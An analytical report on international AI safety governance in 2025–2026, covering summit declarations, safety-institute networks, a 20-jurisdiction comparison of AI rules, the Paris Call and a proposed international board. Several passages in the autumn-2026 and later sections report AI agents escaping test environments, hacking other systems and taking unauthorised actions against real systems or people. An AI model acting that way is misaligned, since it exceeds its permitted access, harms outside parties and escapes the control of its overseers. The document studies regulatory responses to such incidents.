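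At the Seoul summit in May 2024, only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. China did not. Sixteen companies made firmer promises, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Cohere and the UAE's G42. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z AI, was also one of the 16. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below that level. But each chose its own threshold, and no authority could penalise a company that ignored it.

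At the Paris summit in February 2025, the emphasis shifted to wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability, the main aims of the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The statement mentions safety in lists of qualities that AI should have, between "ethical" and "secure". According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*, 58 countries backed the text. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President J. D. Vance warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry, while a British spokesman complained that the text was unclear on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. ICT4Peace's *The Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) suggests that Britain may also have wanted to stay close to Washington.

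India, the first developing country to host the summit, won far broader support in February 2026. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported support from 86 countries and two international organisations. The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It includes the United States, China, Canada, all 27 EU members, all five Nordic countries and every BRICS member except South Africa.

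This agreement was easy to join because it required so little. Each of the declaration's seven themes includes at least one initiative that the governments call voluntary. On security, they endorse "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared collection of testing tools. They do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control over AI, although the models of 2026 were much more capable than those of 2023.

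The Trump administration's dislike of regulation explains part of this shift. But France and India set the agendas of the last two summits, and both wanted investment and access to AI as much as safeguards. The blocs therefore helped move the summits' focus away from severe risks.

### Shared testing and shared science

Summit politics affected technical cooperation less. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members build on earlier partnerships, such as the one in ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. They test the same models to see whether their methods give consistent results. In one exercise they tested a Mistral model and one of Google's open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that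 safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English.

In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December the network they belong to became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new names suited an American government that distrusted the word "safety", and may have helped keep it in the network. The network's main work, comparing test methods, stayed the same.

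None of the network's founding members belonged to the BRICS. China set up its own association of AI safety organisations in 2025, and India has a safety institute.

The *International AI Safety Report* has wider international participation. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero leads it, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries, including China, India and Brazil, nominate members of its advisory panel. It summarises research without recommending policies. The United States declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026.

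The UN General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, a 40-member scientific panel, along with a yearly dialogue on AI governance for all member states. It appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. In Rio, the BRICS leaders had asked for a UN-centred system, and the panel gives their experts a place that the network of institutes does not. But the panel can only report on the evidence, and military AI is outside its remit.

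The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. It covers AI systems in general and imposes no specific duties on developers of general-purpose models, according to Schwab and colleagues.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

National rules are better evidence than declarations, because a government can sign a declaration without changing what any developer must do. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules of 20 middle powers: the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UAE and Britain. The sample includes no Nordic country, so the study covers Denmark, Finland and Sweden only through EU law, and does not cover Norway's or Iceland's own rules.

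Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI, or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. Loss of control over a system and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. The search produced 101 documents, including statutes, national strategies and bills that had not passed.

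The researchers then recorded each relevant section as a separate provision, noting who had to act and whether the text was binding. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, which separates countries without a rule from countries nobody had checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The 382 provisions fall into four areas, and some belong to more than one:

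| Area | What counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessing dangers to a whole sector or to society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the result to an authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Testing a model or system, or checking claims about it | Only 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
| Prohibitions and monitoring | Banning uses, abilities or outcomes, and detecting breaches | 56 percent of the 127 bans do not cover who would notice a breach |
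| Incident reporting | Notifying someone after serious harm | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it |

Sixteen jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas, or 15 if city and regional rules are excluded. Chile is included only because of a bill that two Chilean experts expect to go no further in its present form. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22 percent) are binding law, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments agree on the form of regulation but differ on its force.

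According to their summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But their detailed findings count an article of South Korean law as applying to developers too, so at most two of the 20 jurisdictions impose this duty. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers of frontier models, though it relies on developers to submit them voluntarily.

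Governments also ban uses of AI more often than model capabilities, with 90 provisions compared to 24. The researchers found no ban on offensive cyber capabilities, the kind that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but they left out defence and national-security rules, which may contain such bans.

Among the governments in the sample that belong to the EU, Canadian and BRICS efforts, the differences are wide:

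| Jurisdiction | Areas addressed, out of four | Binding provisions | Who must by law report a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 4 | 26 | Developers |
| Brazil | 4 | 18 | Courts that use AI |
| India | 4 | 1 | Online platforms, for certain offences |
| Canada | 3 | A few | Nobody |
| UAE | 3 | 2 | Nobody |
| South Africa | 0 | 0 | Nobody |

Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. Because they chose the sample deliberately, the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. The team lacked strong readers of Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean and relied partly on AI translation. They recorded what documents require rather than what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country without binding rules may still have effective ones. The study ended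 three days before the Commission gained its main powers over AI developers.

### The autumn of 2026

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to change a model or withdraw it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

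Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs. The Next Web reported that some lawyers consider such tests exempt, because the Act does not cover most research before a product reaches the market. If they are right, the strongest AI law in force may not apply to some of the most worrying incidents so far.

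The United States relied on voluntary promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September. According to Reuters, they agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

France tried to revive international commitments on severe risks. At the G7 summit in June, Emmanuel Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an "international forum" to draw up limits (Newsday (2026)). On 9 November Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed the resulting Paris Call (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris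 call for AI safety and security* (2026)). The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The list did not include any BRICS member, Germany, Sweden, Denmark or the EU.

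The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public collection. Developers agreed to disclose known risks and keep the means to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch one also list verification among the urgent tasks, but the Canadian copy omits it.

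Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, did not object to the text but expected it to fail unless regulators followed up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*. The Call is also weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it does not require companies to name a level of risk at which they would stop. But it goes further on reporting incidents, and it covers models that a company uses only internally.

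Canada has suggested a more permanent arrangement, a "technology stability board" that would regulate AI models internationally. The idea is based on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20, a group of large economies, set up in 2009 after the banking crisis. That board agrees standards and reviews how members apply them, but it has no legal power over members and leaves enforcement to national regulators. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the new board could grow out of the G7 or the G20.

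The choice of parent body would matter because the G7 has no BRICS members, while the G20 includes China, India, Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Indonesia as well as the United States. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants to put AI near the top of its agenda, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A G20 board would probably agree on less, but it would bring together the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

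### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, who worked out what a $500 billion laboratory would require, thinks middle powers should stop trying to regulate frontier developers. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, he argues that such regulation never achieved much and is now counterproductive. The EU keeps delaying its own law, and fining an American developer would carry a political cost. International agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. The Brussels effect, by which EU rules spread abroad, also depended on technology rules attracting little political attention, which is no longer the case. Leicht would rather these countries regulated how their own hospitals, banks and offices use AI.

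Schwab and colleagues find that AI rules outside the EU and South Korea rarely apply to developers before they release a model. The rules instead apply to buyers, online platforms and supervised companies such as banks. If that is right, Leicht's criticism applies mainly to the EU and to bills in countries such as Brazil and Kenya.

Rules on use can also influence developers. If buyers in several large economies ask suppliers for the same safety evidence, developers everywhere have a reason to produce it. Leicht accepts such purchasing rules as long as they do not favour domestic suppliers. Schwab and colleagues found no existing rule that favours them, though the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would.

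A harder problem for Leicht is that some dangers arise before anyone buys the model. The agents that attacked outside systems in July were still being tested, and thieves could steal a model before any hospital or bank had used it. Rules on use cannot deal with either danger, so governments need some influence over the developer, or help from the government that has it.

Leicht has better evidence for his claims about enforcement. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed its high-risk rules, and developers still have no official European standards for general-purpose models. The detailed Code of Practice binds only the companies that sign it, and the same amendments removed the Commission's power to give such codes general legal force. But he needs more evidence that regulation has done harm. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, though mainly because of privacy law, and Europeans lost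 access to Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American order. The first AI Act investigations will be a better test, especially if the US responds with tariffs.

### Conflicting duties

There are few binding duties, so they have little room to conflict. A developer whose model falls between the EU's computing threshold and South Korea's higher one can follow the European rules everywhere without breaking Korean law. India expects some cyber incidents to be reported to its response team within six hours, and Brazil's courts have 72 hours to report problems with generative AI, so a company with customers in both countries can use the shorter deadline.

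Differences in paperwork do not yet stop anyone from testing a model properly, but they still cost money. Christoph warns that the systems companies build while official guidance is missing will be expensive to merge later, which is a reason to agree on formats soon, as the Paris Call's signatories promised to do.

The most plausible direct conflict is between the AI Act and an American order like the one in June. The Act lets the Commission demand access to a model that it wants to evaluate, while such an order would require an American developer to get a licence before showing the model to European officials. A developer that withdrew the model from Europe would escape most future duties, but the Commission could already be investigating what the model had done there. No developer has yet publicly faced this choice.

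### Rival bodies

Neither China's WAICO nor the American-led Pax Silica is mainly a safety body. China and the United States created the rivalry between the two bodies, and the pressure to choose between them comes from Washington's draft letter.

By contrast, the EU, Canada, France and Britain helped to found the network of safety institutes without any BRICS member, and they share responsibility for that exclusion with the United States. Admitting India or Brazil would be fairly easy, since India has an institute and Brazil has more binding AI law than any other country in the study. Admitting China would be harder, because tests for cyberattack or weapons capabilities can reveal how to carry out the attacks or make the weapons.

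All the blocs can take part in the UN panel and dialogue, though the United States voted against the panel's members. So far, having so many organisations has taken up officials' time more than it has divided the blocs. Canada's board would be one more, and would deepen the divide if the G7 founded it and never invited the BRICS.

### Blocked exchange of safety information

Foreign governments already get uneven access to the most dangerous models, as ENISA's long wait for Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic and the US government imposed the limits on Mythos. No European, Canadian or BRICS programme caused those limits, which were possible because Europe depends on American models.

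Other channels have stayed open. Britain's institute, Anthropic and OpenAI all published accounts of the July incidents. The American evaluator METR advises the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risks under contract. Researchers nominated by China and by Western governments still contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*.

Middle powers fail less visibly, by collecting very little information that they could share. In Schwab and colleagues' study, 65 percent of the risk-assessment provisions expressly do not require the result to go to an authority. Every reporting duty they found covers only what one organisation controls. If models from three developers failed in the same way in three countries, no body would be responsible for noticing. The public collection of test results planned in Paris could help, but companies would have to submit their failures as well as their successes.

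### Developers that no rule covers

The largest American developers must follow California's law on frontier models, and the AI Act when they sell in Europe. Chinese developers must follow Chinese rules on public AI services. The clearest gaps are in Canada, India and the UAE, where no law requires developers to test a general-purpose model before release or to report a serious accident involving one.

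The governments chose these gaps. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Ottawa prefers to regulate sector by sector because it prioritizes bringing AI to market, and that its voluntary code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it. The same study suggests that countries with a stronger AI industry tend to choose voluntary rules, while Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted some of the strictest bills. The sample is too small to show that this holds generally.

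The gap does limited harm while these developers remain behind the leaders, and Cohere must follow the AI Act for any model it offers in the EU. But a model trained with the full capacity of Sarvam's reserved chips would count as a systemic risk in Europe, and India has no such category. Canada would face the same problem on a larger scale if it hosted a laboratory like the one Leicht described. That laboratory could train a frontier model and use it internally with no legal duty in Canada to tell the government what its tests found.
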